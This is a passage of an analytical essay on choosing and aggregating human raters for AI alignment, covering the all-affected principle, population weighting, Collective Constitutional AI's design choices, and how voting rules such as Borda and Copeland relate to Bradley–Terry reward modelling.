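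The all-affected principle would include both the Mexicans and the grandmother, but it is harder to say whom it would exclude. Her doctors have some stake in whether patients know their diagnosis, and so do other families who follow the same custom. Whelan objected that the principle would require a different group of voters for every decision. A developer could hardly recruit a new pool for every prompt. Arrhenius replies that an ideal can be correct even if nobody can apply it exactly, and that it can still show which practical arrangements are better. By that standard, a pool for questions about terminal illness is better if it includes patients.

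In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin (2007) raised a deeper problem with the all-affected principle. Whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, and that depends on who votes. He concluded that the principle should cover everyone any possible decision might affect, which is nearly everyone in the world. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* defends this as the only coherent reading, but argues that the principle then cannot draw boundaries, which was its original purpose.

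Representing all of humanity avoids favouring any country or company. But nobody has a list of all living people from which to draw a sample, and many people could not rate English text or get online. Including everyone also gives people a say in matters that hardly concern them. Arrhenius, for example, thinks the school curriculum in Waco, Texas, is none of Icelanders' business.

Even a panel of everyone alive would leave out people who are not yet born. Advice about one grandmother barely affects them, but a model's views on climate change or public debt might. They cannot rate anything, so a developer would have to choose someone alive to speak for them, with no sample of future opinion to check that choice against. *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* treats future generations as a case where adding up people's interests has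 to give way to an epistemic model of democracy, which values voting as a way to find the right answer.

On an epistemic model, the boundary would be different for living people too. Arrhenius suggests that the criterion would be competence at getting the answers right. A developer who wanted the correct advice about the grandmother might prefer hospice nurses to a cross-section of the public, but would need a way to tell who is competent in moral matters.

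### Counting people or counting countries

After choosing a population, the developer still has to decide how much each member counts. Suppose a model serves two countries, one with nine times as many people as the other. In the larger country 70% of people accept a certain reply, and in the smaller one 20% do. If every person counts equally, acceptance is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 20% = 65%. If every country counts equally, it is (70% + 20%) / 2 = 45%. The same opinions give a majority for the reply under the first method but not the second.

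Training could widen the gap. If accepting the reply means preferring it to the only alternative, and training is as strong as in the grandmother example (β = 5), a model trained on the 65% figure would give the reply about 96% of the time, and one trained on the 45% figure about 27%.

Counting people treats everyone equally, whichever side of a border they live on. Counting countries prevents a large country from outvoting a small one in every dispute, and may appeal to those who think communities have a right to their own customs. But it gives each resident of the smaller country nine times the weight of a resident of the larger one, and splitting the larger country into two with the same views would change the result to 53%.

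Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes*, defend a third method, which weights each person's vote by how much the decision affects their interests. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* also points out that if people have a right to participate because of their interests, it is not obvious that they should participate equally. In the two-country case, acceptance falls from 65% to 50% if the reply affects people in the smaller country six times as much, and lower if it affects them more. The method seems fair if the reply concerns, say, the smaller country's funeral customs. But someone has to measure how much the reply affects each person, and people who dislike it have a reason to exaggerate.

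The same issue arises in real data. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate the offensiveness of online comments. At least 500 came from each of eight regions, and North America supplied almost exactly as many raters as the region that includes India, although India alone has about four times the population of the United States. Pooling these ratings without weights therefore counts regions more or less equally. One comment complained about transgender athletes and students and blamed feminism. In four regions (the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania), a majority of raters called it offensive, but in the other four a majority did not. Counting regions equally produces a tie, while weighting them by population would favour the side that includes India and China.

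Those regional verdicts are shaky because the study guaranteed only three raters per region for each comment, so two people could form a majority. The researchers set quotas for gender and age, but they recruited through an online panel and required good English. They acknowledge that their participants may not represent the regions' populations well. They aimed to show how ordinary annotation practices can bring cultural bias into a model, and English-speaking annotators were a reasonable choice for that purpose.

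### Which features should match?

Suppose the developer has decided to represent one country and count everyone equally. Half the population is religious, but only a fifth of the panel is. If 20% of religious people and 70% of everyone else accept a reply, acceptance is 45% in the population (0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 70%) but 60% in the panel (0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 70%). The panel could match the census on age and gender and still give the wrong majority, because religious people of every age and gender might be less likely to join.

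If the developer has asked panel members about their religion, weighting can correct this. Each religious member gets a weight of 2.5 and each other member 0.625, which brings acceptance back to 45%. Weighting makes the estimate less precise. By a standard approximation, 1,000 people weighted this way give an estimate about as precise as 640 unweighted people would. The correction also assumes that religious people on the panel think like religious people elsewhere. If the religious people who join online panels are less devout and 40% of them accept the reply, the weighted figure is 55%, still above half when the true figure is 45%.

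Religion matters in this example by assumption. To find out what matters in practice, researchers have tested how well different facts about raters predict their ratings. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict individual raters' choices. They gave it either no information about the rater, the rater's demographics, some of the rater's earlier ratings, or a value profile. Another language model wrote each value profile, a short description of what the rater seems to care about, from the earlier ratings. The researchers then measured how much each kind of information improved predictions for raters who were not in the training data.

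Earlier ratings helped most, and the best value profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in them. Demographics generally added little, except on OpinionQA, a dataset of Americans' answers to opinion surveys, where political affiliation predicted answers well. This exception may be important here because a question about abortion is more like an opinion survey question than a judgment of whether a comment is toxic. The study's one dataset of moral judgments had no demographic information, so the study could not show whether demographics help predict those judgments.

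*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for 2,614 American annotators, who had judged such things as the politeness of emails and the offensiveness of Reddit comments. The researchers trained a model to predict each person's ratings, sometimes giving it the person's age, gender, race and education and sometimes an identification number. For annotators in the training data, demographics improved the predictions a little and the number improved them much more. Neither made an appreciable difference for new annotators. The small benefit from demographics came mainly from annotators whose combination of characteristics was unique, so the model had apparently used the combination to identify individuals rather than learning how people of a given age or race tend to rate.

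Developers still need to consider demographics, because a characteristic can be nearly useless for predicting individuals' opinions and still affect the average. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another accept a reply, and the groups are equally large. Group membership explains only 4% of the variation in opinion, but a panel with 80% of its members from the first group would show 56% acceptance when the true figure is 50%. The two prediction studies give a reason to doubt that matching on demographics is enough, but they don't show that it is useless.

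Davani and colleagues compared grouping people by region with grouping them by moral values. Participants answered a questionnaire about six values, including care, loyalty and purity, and the researchers sorted them into six clusters by their answers. They then divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else, so a score above 1 means the group has a distinctive view. The regions scored between 1.00 and 1.36, and the moral clusters between 0.75 and 1.46, with the highest score going to a cluster whose members cared little about purity. The regions were generally more distinct, but no moral cluster coincided with a region, so a developer who matched raters on region would not automatically match them on moral values, or vice versa.

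The study also shows how a balanced pool can become unbalanced after recruitment. Participants could answer that they did not understand a comment, and the researchers excluded those answers from their later analysis. People in North America, Western Europe and Oceania gave that answer about 6% of the time, compared with about 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the region around China. Women gave it more often than men. The differences are small, but recruitment quotas cannot correct them. Screening participants, as was done in Collective Constitutional AI, can also change a pool's make-up.

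In practice, the most informative features are the hardest to match. A census counts the women over 50 in a country, but it doesn't record people's value profiles. A developer could estimate these by giving a moral questionnaire to a probability sample, then use the results to set quotas or weights for its raters. A few categories might be enough for some topics. When Sorensen and colleagues sorted raters into two groups by value profile, the groups preserved 60% of the useful information about ratings of chatbot safety and 51% for the opinion surveys. Two groups worked less well for hate speech and moral judgments, which suggests that a few quotas would miss much of the disagreement about morality.

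### What an explicit frame adds

A survey statistician could accept all these difficulties and still deny that every pool is equally arbitrary. If a developer names its target population and its frame, other people can check how many adults the frame omits, how many of those invited took part, and whether the panel has too few religious people. If it does, they know which way the result is likely to be wrong and can estimate by how much. Nobody can calculate the coverage error of a pool made up of whoever answered an advertisement, because it has no target population, and nobody knows what chance any given person had of joining.

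This is a strong reply to the complaint that one group of raters is as good as another. It also addresses the contingency worry, because researchers can estimate how much other raters would have disagreed instead of just supposing that they might have. Quota samples from online panels fall in between. Researchers can compare them with the census on any feature they recorded, but they cannot calculate a margin of error without assuming that the people who joined the panel resemble those who did not.

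Even with a good sampling frame, a statistician doesn't know the views of people who refused to take part, and the usual ways of estimating them, such as pursuing a small sample of refusers until they answer, are expensive and incomplete. Sampling error is also relative to a chosen population and a chosen way of counting it. If two developers surveyed everyone in the two countries, but one gave each person equal weight and the other gave each country equal weight, they would still report 65% and 45%.

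## What did Collective Constitutional AI leave to its designers?

After recruiting a sample of people, a developer still has to turn what they say into something a model can learn from. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that experiments with public input into AI, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. They turned the results into a constitution and trained a model on it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes the experiment. Members of the public proposed most of the constitution's principles. The designers decided which proposals to keep, how much agreement a principle needed and how to word it, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

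### Who took part and what they could vote on

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography, but its tools could not match them on race. The researchers also admitted only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read a news article about it in the past four months. Huang and colleagues assumed that this would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it by March 2023. But more people have heard of a product than have recently discussed it and read about it, so the sample probably represents Americans who followed AI better than it represents Americans in general.

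Participants used Polis, an open-source website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass/unsure" on short statements. They had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. They did not discuss the statements with one another, although the researchers later suggested that discussion might have produced more considered views.

The researchers started the vote with 21 "seed" statements of their own to show participants what a suitable rule looked like. They had adapted seven of these from Anthropic's existing constitution. They think the seeds made little difference, because participants ended up with 275 statements to vote on. But nine of the seeds reappear in the final constitution, alone or merged with similar proposals, so about one in eight of the public's 75 principles began at least partly with the researchers. Five of those nine came from Anthropic's document, and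 one, which favours the response that is "least threatening or aggressive", has the same wording in both constitutions. Participants might have proposed most of these rules anyway, and other seeds, including one about protecting free speech even when the content is offensive, did not make the final list.

Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and moderation reduced them to 275. According to Anthropic's blog post *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), the Collective Intelligence Project moderated alone, using criteria set beforehand. It removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant or technically impossible to follow. Much of this was probably routine, but the moderators also removed a statement that AI should report illegal activity, because the chatbot had no means of doing so. That reason would not apply to a model that can send email. They also removed a proposal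 to bar people with criminal records from using AI. This proposal expresses a view about values, although no rule for choosing between two responses could put it into effect. Anthropic accepted that reasonable people could disagree with these decisions.

### How much agreement a principle needed

Polis arranges the votes in a table, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Principal components analysis reduces each row to two numbers, which place the participant on a map near others who voted similarly. A clustering algorithm, k-means, then divides the participants on the map into groups, and in this experiment it found two. The groups depend on how people voted, not on their demographics.

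Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, or GAC, which is the product of the groups' agreement rates. For a statement s and two groups, the formula is

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

where each P is the estimated chance that a random member of the group agrees with the statement. The score is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if nobody in one of the groups does. The purpose is to stop a large group from outvoting a small one. Scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70.

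The researchers split the highest-scoring statements into separate ideas and stopped when they had 95, the number they had counted in Anthropic's own constitution. This set the cut-off score at 0.723. If Anthropic's constitution had contained fewer ideas, statements would have needed more agreement to be included, and some of the public's principles would have been left out.

Suppose 90% of group A and 80% of group B agree with a rule about privacy, while 86% and 85% agree with a rule about politeness. The formula multiplies the two groups' agreement rates, so the privacy rule scores 0.72 and fails, while the politeness rule scores 0.731 and passes. But Polis reported 708 people in group A and 386 in group B, so 86.5% of all participants support the privacy rule and only 85.6% support the politeness rule. The less popular rule passes because the groups differ less about it. The formula doesn't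 always favour the rule with more support in its less supportive group, either. Agreement of 100% and 75% scores 0.75 and passes, while 84% in both groups scores 0.706 and fails. Each of these results might be fair, but the participants did not vote on what counts as fair.

The two groups add up to 1,094 people, 92 more than the paper's 1,002. Anthropic notes that its picture of the groups used raw data, from before the researchers removed invalid participants, which probably explains the difference. The reported average of 34 votes per person also suggests a larger number, since 38,252 votes at that average implies about 1,125 people. The discrepancy does not change the example, because the privacy rule is more popular whenever group A has more than about 56% of participants, and group A would still have 61% if all 92 extra people were removed from it.

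A cut-off with three decimal places also implies more precision than the votes can support. Each participant voted on only a fraction of the statements. If the votes were spread evenly over the 275 remaining statements, each received about 139, roughly 90 from group A and 49 from group B. For a statement with 85% agreement in both groups, the usual formula for random samples gives the score a standard error of about 0.05. The median score was 0.70, so many statements were probably close enough to the cut-off for a second sample to move them across it.

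Group-aware consensus also protects only the groups that the algorithm finds. Suppose a tenth of the participants reject a statement that everyone else accepts, and all the objectors are in group A, which has 65% of the participants. Agreement is then 85% in group A and 100% in group B, so the statement scores 0.85 and passes easily. If the algorithm had placed the objectors in their own group, the score would have been zero. A minority has a good chance of forming its own group if it disagrees with others on many statements, but not if it disagrees on only a few.

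The rule also excludes statements on which the two groups disagree. The rejected statements included one that the AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, and another that it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Huang and colleagues saw the generally high agreement as a sign that public participation could transcend partisan divides. But the contingency worry is mostly about disputed questions, on which a constitution of widely accepted statements gives little guidance.

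### How statements became training data

In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a grader model assesses harmlessness by choosing which of two responses better fits a principle. The researchers therefore rewrote the public's statements by hand as instructions for choosing between responses. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful", which hardly changes its meaning. But "The AI should never sexually harass users" became a preference for the response least likely to be "viewed as sexual harassment by users", which replaced a ban on harassment with a comparison of how users might react.

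The researchers also merged statements that they considered similar. One participant wanted information that reflected both sides of the political spectrum, but the merged principle refers to "all sides of a situation" and does not mention politics. The researchers merged duplicates because an idea that appears in several principles has more opportunities to influence the grader. The final constitution still has some repetition, with two principles against misinformation and several in favour of truthfulness.

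Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists the 75 resulting principles beside the company's own 58. Several of the public's principles bear on whether to tell the grandmother about her cancer. Respect for human autonomy seems to favour telling her. Promoting "good mental health" might favour silence, and so might helping communities to flourish together, if her family counts as a community. Another principle is to prefer responses that acknowledge more than one correct answer. People can endorse all of these and still disagree about the grandmother. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that they left the model to decide how to trade one principle off against another.

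The constitution also replaced only part of what hired raters had contributed. The researchers trained the model on existing human feedback about helpfulness, which did not come from the 1,002 participants, and then had to balance helpfulness against harmlessness. They initially weighted harmlessness so heavily that one early model answered "hey" by apologising for its earlier responses. The team reduced that weight after people had evaluated the models. Participants did not vote on the weighting, which Anthropic wrote mattered much more than the team had expected.

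### What the public's constitution changed

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one with the public's principles and the other with Anthropic's. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution emphasised objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more, and it more often described desirable behaviour than behaviour to avoid.

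The models were about equally capable. The public model scored 72.3% on a test of general knowledge and 85.6% on school mathematics, while the Anthropic-constitution model scored 72.4% and 85.2%. The public model was less biased on all nine dimensions of BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't include enough information to answer it. The difference was especially large for disability and physical appearance. Only the public's constitution has a principle about disabled people, so the public's input may well have caused part of this difference. But Anthropic described the overall difference in bias as small, and the researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so they could not tell how much the scores vary between training runs.

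The public model's answers to opinion surveys were less like Americans' answers than the Anthropic-constitution model's were. On OpinionQA, which compares the spread of a model's answers with the spread of answers from different political groups, the public model scored 2 to 3 percentage points lower for every group, from very conservative to very liberal. A shift to the left would have raised its score for liberals and lowered it for conservatives. Huang and colleagues think it scored lower for everyone because it more often declined to give an opinion, which people answering a survey seldom do. The public had asked for impartiality, so many participants may have wanted a model that refuses to take sides, even on issues where they have firm views themselves, such as abortion.

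This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not report a comparison that excluded the refusals. They also found no measurable change in which political groups the model resembled most. According to Anthropic, both models were slightly closer to liberals than to conservatives. That lean presumably came from something the models shared, such as their initial training text or the helpfulness ratings, and having a more representative group write the constitution did not remove it.

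The researchers also paid American contractors to talk to pairs of models and choose the responses they preferred. They found no significant difference in helpfulness, but the paper describes the harmlessness result inconsistently. Its table gives the Anthropic-constitution model a "harmfulness" score 22 points higher than the public model's. The text calls the same figures harmlessness scores and says the gap is only just statistically significant, then concludes that people found the Anthropic-constitution model slightly more *helpful*. The earlier blog post reported no significant difference at all. The method as described in the text suggests that a higher score means more harmless, in which case the public model did slightly worse, but the table's label implies the opposite. Either way the gap is small, because 22 points on the Elo scale used here correspond to winning about 53% of comparisons.

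### Which decisions had reasons?

The designers explained many of their decisions in the paper and the blog post, but not all of them.

| Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Recruit only US adults | A reasonable and manageable first step |
| Screen out people unfamiliar with AI | Pilot participants sent spam and off-topic statements |
| Supply seed statements | Pilot participants were confused without examples |
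| Use Polis | Both organisations had experience with it or its team |
| Rank by group-aware consensus | Protects smaller groups from the majority |
| Stop at 95 ideas | Easier comparison, and less risk of training failing |
| Merge similar statements | Stops repeated ideas from counting more |
| Use the same training prompts for both models | Isolates the effect of the constitution |
| Recruit about 1,000 people | None |
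| Give every principle equal weight | None |
| Leave conflicts between principles to the model | None |

Most of the stated reasons are practical. Only the reasons for merging statements and for using group-aware consensus concern how much influence different people or ideas should have. Practical reasons can still be good ones. For example, removing spam makes sense because a developer can learn nothing from it about what the public wants. The researchers had also tried other ways of explaining AI to participants before turning to screening. But most of these reasons have nothing to do with who judges well, so they do not resolve the contingency worry.

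The designers later doubted some of their own choices. Anthropic called the shared prompts "likely a mistake", because some of the public's principles might not be relevant to any of them. For example, a principle about disabled people has little effect if no prompt concerns disability. Anthropic was also unsure about merging duplicates, since keeping them would in some ways have better preserved majority opinion.

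The designers' unexplained decisions may matter more. Participants could agree or disagree with a rule, but they could not say that honesty mattered more to them than friendliness. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that some principles were probably more important to people than others. Equal weighting treats them all as equally important, and the grandmother's case depends on how much each principle counts.

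### Do models follow their principles?

The wording of a principle matters only if training makes models follow it, and Huang and colleagues did not measure this directly. They published examples that two of the researchers had designed to bring out differences between the models. Asked for a very scary story, the public model declined, in line with a principle favouring the least scary response, and the other model told one. Asked whether it could learn new things, the public model answered "Absolutely!" and said it became smarter with more data, while the other model more accurately replied that its knowledge did not change with new experiences. The researchers took the public model's answer as agreement with a principle about learning from mistakes, but following that principle may have made the model less truthful, contrary to several other principles.

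Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, tested adherence more systematically. They trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on Anthropic's 58 principles and gave it 300 prompts. For each principle, a separate copy of Llama 3 judged whether the trained model or the untrained one had followed it better. The trained model won 45.5% of the time on average, where 50% would mean it did no better than the original. It did best on principles about avoiding aggression (62.7%) and not giving medical advice (62.0%), and worst on those about ethical awareness (23.3%), putting humanity first (24.7%) and friendliness (25.7%). They concluded that models follow specific, negative principles better than abstract, positive ones.

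If that is generally true, it is a problem for the public's constitution, because more than half of its principles encourage good qualities. But Kyrychenko and colleagues used training data and prompts from a dataset about harmful requests, and a model that learns to refuse such requests may seem less friendly than one that answers them. The same training raised the model's score on a test of resisting misuse from 0.493 to 0.700, so it clearly had some effect. A small model may also be a poor judge of whether a response puts humanity first. The researchers also did not train a model on the public's constitution or use Anthropic's training method.

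In another part of the study, Kyrychenko and colleagues asked Llama 3 to apply 185 principles, one at a time, to pairs of responses that people had already compared. It chose the response people preferred 57.8% of the time on average, not much better than guessing. Positively worded principles had 27% higher odds of leading to the preferred response than negatively worded ones. Designers may therefore face a trade-off, since positive wording seems to capture people's preferences better but may be harder to train into a model. The researchers left the public constitution out of this test because the participants' statements had been modified. They instead used 40 of the statements people had voted on, the 20 with the most agreement and the 20 with the most disagreement.

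### Arguments for and against the process

The designers never claimed to have removed their own judgment. They defend their decisions partly by saying that developers usually make such decisions without disclosing them, whereas Huang and colleagues published their data and code. Anyone can recalculate the constitution with a different cut-off and see which principles change, which is impossible when a company keeps its raters' judgments private. Huang and colleagues also cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel's view that people who disagree about principles may still accept the result of a fair process. Every participant could propose rules and had an equal vote, which is a reasonable answer to the complaint that nobody consulted the public. But participants had no vote on the screening, the moderation or the cut-off.

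According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, public input is crucial if generative AI is going to shape how people work, communicate and interact on a mass scale. Anthropic gave a different reason in a policy memo: public input can reveal blind spots in a model's design. Accessibility for disabled people, which was missing from the company's constitution, is a good example. Public input can reveal such a gap only if a participant thinks of the problem and enough others agree that it matters.

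Critics want the public to have more control over what the principles mean in practice. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) proposes writing constitutions through public hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations, whether the government or a company runs the AI. It also proposes "AI courts", public bodies that would decide how the principles apply to particular cases and build up examples for training. A court could decide, for instance, whether respect for autonomy requires telling the grandmother. This would leave the grader model less room to interpret the principle, but it would give more to the court's members, whom somebody would have to appoint.

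Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, agrees that rules need cases. In a well-known example from legal philosophy, a ban on vehicles in a park does not settle what counts as a vehicle until people apply it to particular cases. Caputo also suggests that a grader model may apply the core meaning of a word more consistently than human raters do, but lose the other meanings that people give it. If raters disagree about whether keeping the diagnosis from the grandmother is disrespectful, their ratings at least record the disagreement, whereas a single grader may apply one interpretation every time.

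Caputo adds that experiments of this kind have involved only a tiny fraction of Americans, and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has fully incorporated the results into its models. Anthropic also kept control over whether to adopt what the public had written. When the *New York Times* reported on the experiment in October 2023, Claude was still using the company's original constitution.

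## Would one representative panel yield one verdict?

Even a perfectly representative panel may not settle what a model should say, because different rules for combining its members' judgments can produce different verdicts. Collective Constitutional AI deliberately used group-aware consensus. The usual way of fitting a reward model applies a different rule, and its result depends on which responses the raters see as well as on what they think of them.

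### One panel, three winners

Suppose 100 people represent the target population exactly. Each of them ranks three replies to the grandchild whose family is hiding the grandmother's cancer from her:

- A: tell her.
- B: go along with the family and say nothing.
- C: ask her how much she wants to know about her illness, and act on her answer.

| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
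|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | A (tell) | B (say nothing) | C (ask) |
| 20 | A (tell) | C (ask) | B (say nothing) |
| 34 | B (say nothing) | C (ask) | A (tell) |
| 12 | C (ask) | A (tell) | B (say nothing) |
| 17 | C (ask) | B (say nothing) | A (tell) |

The people in the first row might think that asking would frighten her without telling her anything.

The plurality rule counts only first choices. A gets 37, B gets 34 and C gets 29, so the advice is to tell her.

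A developer could instead hold a majority vote on each pair of replies. B beats both A and C by 51 to 49, and C beats A by 63 to 37. B is therefore a Condorcet winner, a reply that beats every rival. The Copeland rule ranks replies by how many of these votes they win, so it puts B first, and the advice is to say nothing.

The Borda rule adds up the votes each reply gets across its contests. A gets 49 + 37 = 86, B gets 51 + 51 = 102, and C wins with 49 + 63 = 112, so the advice is now to ask her.

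B and C can both be defended. B would beat either alternative in a head-to-head vote, and only 17 people rank C last. A is harder to defend because 51 people rank it last and it would lose to both B and C, even though more people rank it first than any other reply.

A larger panel would not help. In a country of 100 million people with opinions in the same proportions, the three rules would still pick three different replies.

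### Which rule does ordinary training use?

The Bradley–Terry model looks like a way to measure what people prefer, with no voting involved. But Halpern and colleagues show that, under ideal conditions, fitting it amounts to applying the Borda rule. They define a response's Borda score as the chance that a random member of the population prefers it to a response drawn at random from the candidates:

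Borda(y) = average of P(y preferred to z), over candidates z

The theorem assumes that the developer knows exactly what share of the population prefers each response in every pair, and that the reward model can give any response any score. Under these assumptions, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores rank the responses in the same order as their Borda scores. Versions of the result go back to work by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on ranking players in tournaments.

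The proof is short. Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the observed comparisons most probable. Raising a response's score improves the fit as long as the model predicts fewer wins for that response than it really gets, and worsens the fit once the model predicts more. At the best fit, the predicted and actual win rates are therefore equal for every response:

Borda(y) = average of 1 / (1 + e^(r(z) − r(y))), over candidates z

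The right-hand side depends on y only through its score r(y), and it rises as r(y) rises. So a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted score.

If the 100 raters compare each pair of replies equally often, the fitted scores are about −0.19 for A, 0.03 for B and 0.16 for C. These scores predict that C beats B in 53% of comparisons, although 51% of the raters prefer B. With only one score per reply, the scoring model cannot reproduce all three majorities, so it matches each reply's average win rate. If the starting model gives the three replies equally often and training is as strong as in the earlier grandmother example (β = 5), the trained model advises asking her (C) about 59% of the time, saying nothing (B) 30% and telling her (A) 10%.

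Halpern and colleagues add that many prominent developers first reduce the judgments on each pair to a majority label and treat the minority's votes as noise. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these labels produces the Copeland rule, because averaging win rates of 0 or 1 amounts to counting the contests each reply has won. In the relabelled data B wins all its comparisons, C wins only those against A, and A wins none, so the advice changes from asking the grandmother to saying nothing. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) likens reward-model training in general to the Copeland rule, but on Halpern and colleagues' account this is right only when the developer takes majorities first.

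Real reward models don't meet the theorem's conditions. They learn from few comparisons and use a single set of parameters to score every response, so changing one score changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) examines reward models that score a response by a weighted sum of its features, and points out that they cannot implement the Borda rule. Halpern and colleagues describe a more serious failure, in which such a model scores one response below another even though every rater prefers the first. This can happen because the same weights have to fit all the comparisons, and the best overall compromise may get a unanimous pair wrong. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy showed that reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can prevent this and also make the model follow pairwise majorities when they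 are consistent with one another. The Borda result is therefore best read as describing what the standard method aims at, which a particular reward model may miss.

### The replies on offer

The Borda score is an average over the candidate responses, so it depends on how common each kind of response is among them. In the 100-rater example, C does 12 points better than B against A, since it wins 63 votes where B wins 51. Against the other candidates, C does one point worse. (B wins 51 votes against C, while C ties with other copies of itself at 50. B ties with copies of itself at 50, while C wins 49 against B.) If A makes up a share *a* of the candidates, C's lead over B in points is

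12a − (1 − a) = 13a − 1

This is negative when *a*, the share of candidates that advise telling the grandmother, is less than one in thirteen. B then overtakes C, and the advice changes from asking her to saying nothing, even though no rater has changed their mind.

The candidates usually come from a language model. Suppose two developers recruit the same perfect panel, but one starts with a model that advises honesty a third of the time and the other with one that does so 5% of the time. The first will end up with C and the second with B. The first developer's raters chose C partly because they saw a lot of A, which most of them dislike.

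Paraphrases can change the mix in the same way. A model might produce one response that recommends telling her and a dozen that differ only in how they suggest asking her what she wants to know. With one A, one B and twelve versions of C, A is only one candidate in fourteen, and B wins. The extra versions of C, the compromise, make it lose because they reduce the share of A, the reply it does best against.

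Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the standard method, Bradley–Terry fitting, is not robust to near-duplicate responses, which they call approximate clones, even when the comparisons reflect the raters' views exactly. A method is robust to approximate clones if adding a response almost identical to an existing one gives the two almost the same score and barely changes the other responses' scores.

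They used descriptions of Paris to illustrate the problem. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and also played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original descriptions gave the highest average score to romance. When the researchers added near-duplicate descriptions and retrained the model, art came first, even though the simulated raters' tastes hadn't changed.

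Their remedy is to weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. In one example, the space is a square with candidates at three corners, weighted 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth candidate very close to one of those corners splits that corner's weight between the two, leaving them with 0.025 and 0.395, and changes the other weights only slightly. In the Paris study, the weighted method gave each topic about the same score with or without the duplicates.

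Halpern and colleagues chose the Paris case to show the problem, and they say it does not reveal how common near-duplicates are in practice. The weighted method also requires someone to define the space of responses and the distance between them. Software that measures similarity may rate "Tell her tonight" and "tell her after the wedding" as almost identical, though the family might see them as very different. Halpern and colleagues accept that the designer must now decide what counts as a duplicate instead of finding duplicates. The method also keeps the one-in-thirteen threshold, which now applies to A's share of the response space.

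### When the responses are too alike

Candidate replies can also be so similar that raters cannot express what they disagree about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model offers four secular replies, even a perfectly representative panel can only show which secular reply it likes best.

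To see how often this happens, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited samples that matched each country's population on age, gender, education and region, and also on race in the United States. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice or help with writing, and chose among four responses to each. One was the default response from the model Llama 3.3. The researchers had prepared the other three to represent two opposing values and a balance between them.

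The analysis used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. In every country, people's choices were spread widely along both dimensions, with the average person near the middle. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers fell on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of people had scores at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring models.

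Some of the spread among people is probably due to chance, since each person's scores rest on about 14 choices at the average rate for most prompts, and fewer if they often preferred Llama's answer. But chance doesn't explain why the models all fall on the same side of the average person. The models' tilt was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

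Preference datasets usually contain several answers sampled independently from a model. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers this way, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time, averaged across models. Making the sampling more random did not reliably help, because it varied the wording more than the values. Asking a single model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values" raised the figures to 60% and 53%. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely.

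The difference affected what models could learn. The researchers tried four alignment methods, including DPO, on conversations from PRISM, and all four had trouble steering a model towards any of the values when trained on the original responses. Responses from a single model with negatively correlated sampling were much better training data, even though PRISM's came from 21 models. Sana and colleagues trained on PRISM's original responses, so this also limits what a model could have learned from their representative panel. Zhang and colleagues used negatively correlated sampling to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries.

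Negatively correlated sampling is clearly better than never showing religious raters a religious answer. But the mix it produces isn't neutral, because someone writes the instruction and the model then selects which values are diverse enough to include. If the instruction raises the share of replies that advise telling the grandmother from 5% to 25%, the Borda winner among the 100 raters changes from B to C.

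### How much people care

The rankings also do not measure how strongly people hold their preferences. If one rater finds it slightly kinder to say nothing and another thinks that hiding the diagnosis would be a terrible betrayal, each still contributes one vote.

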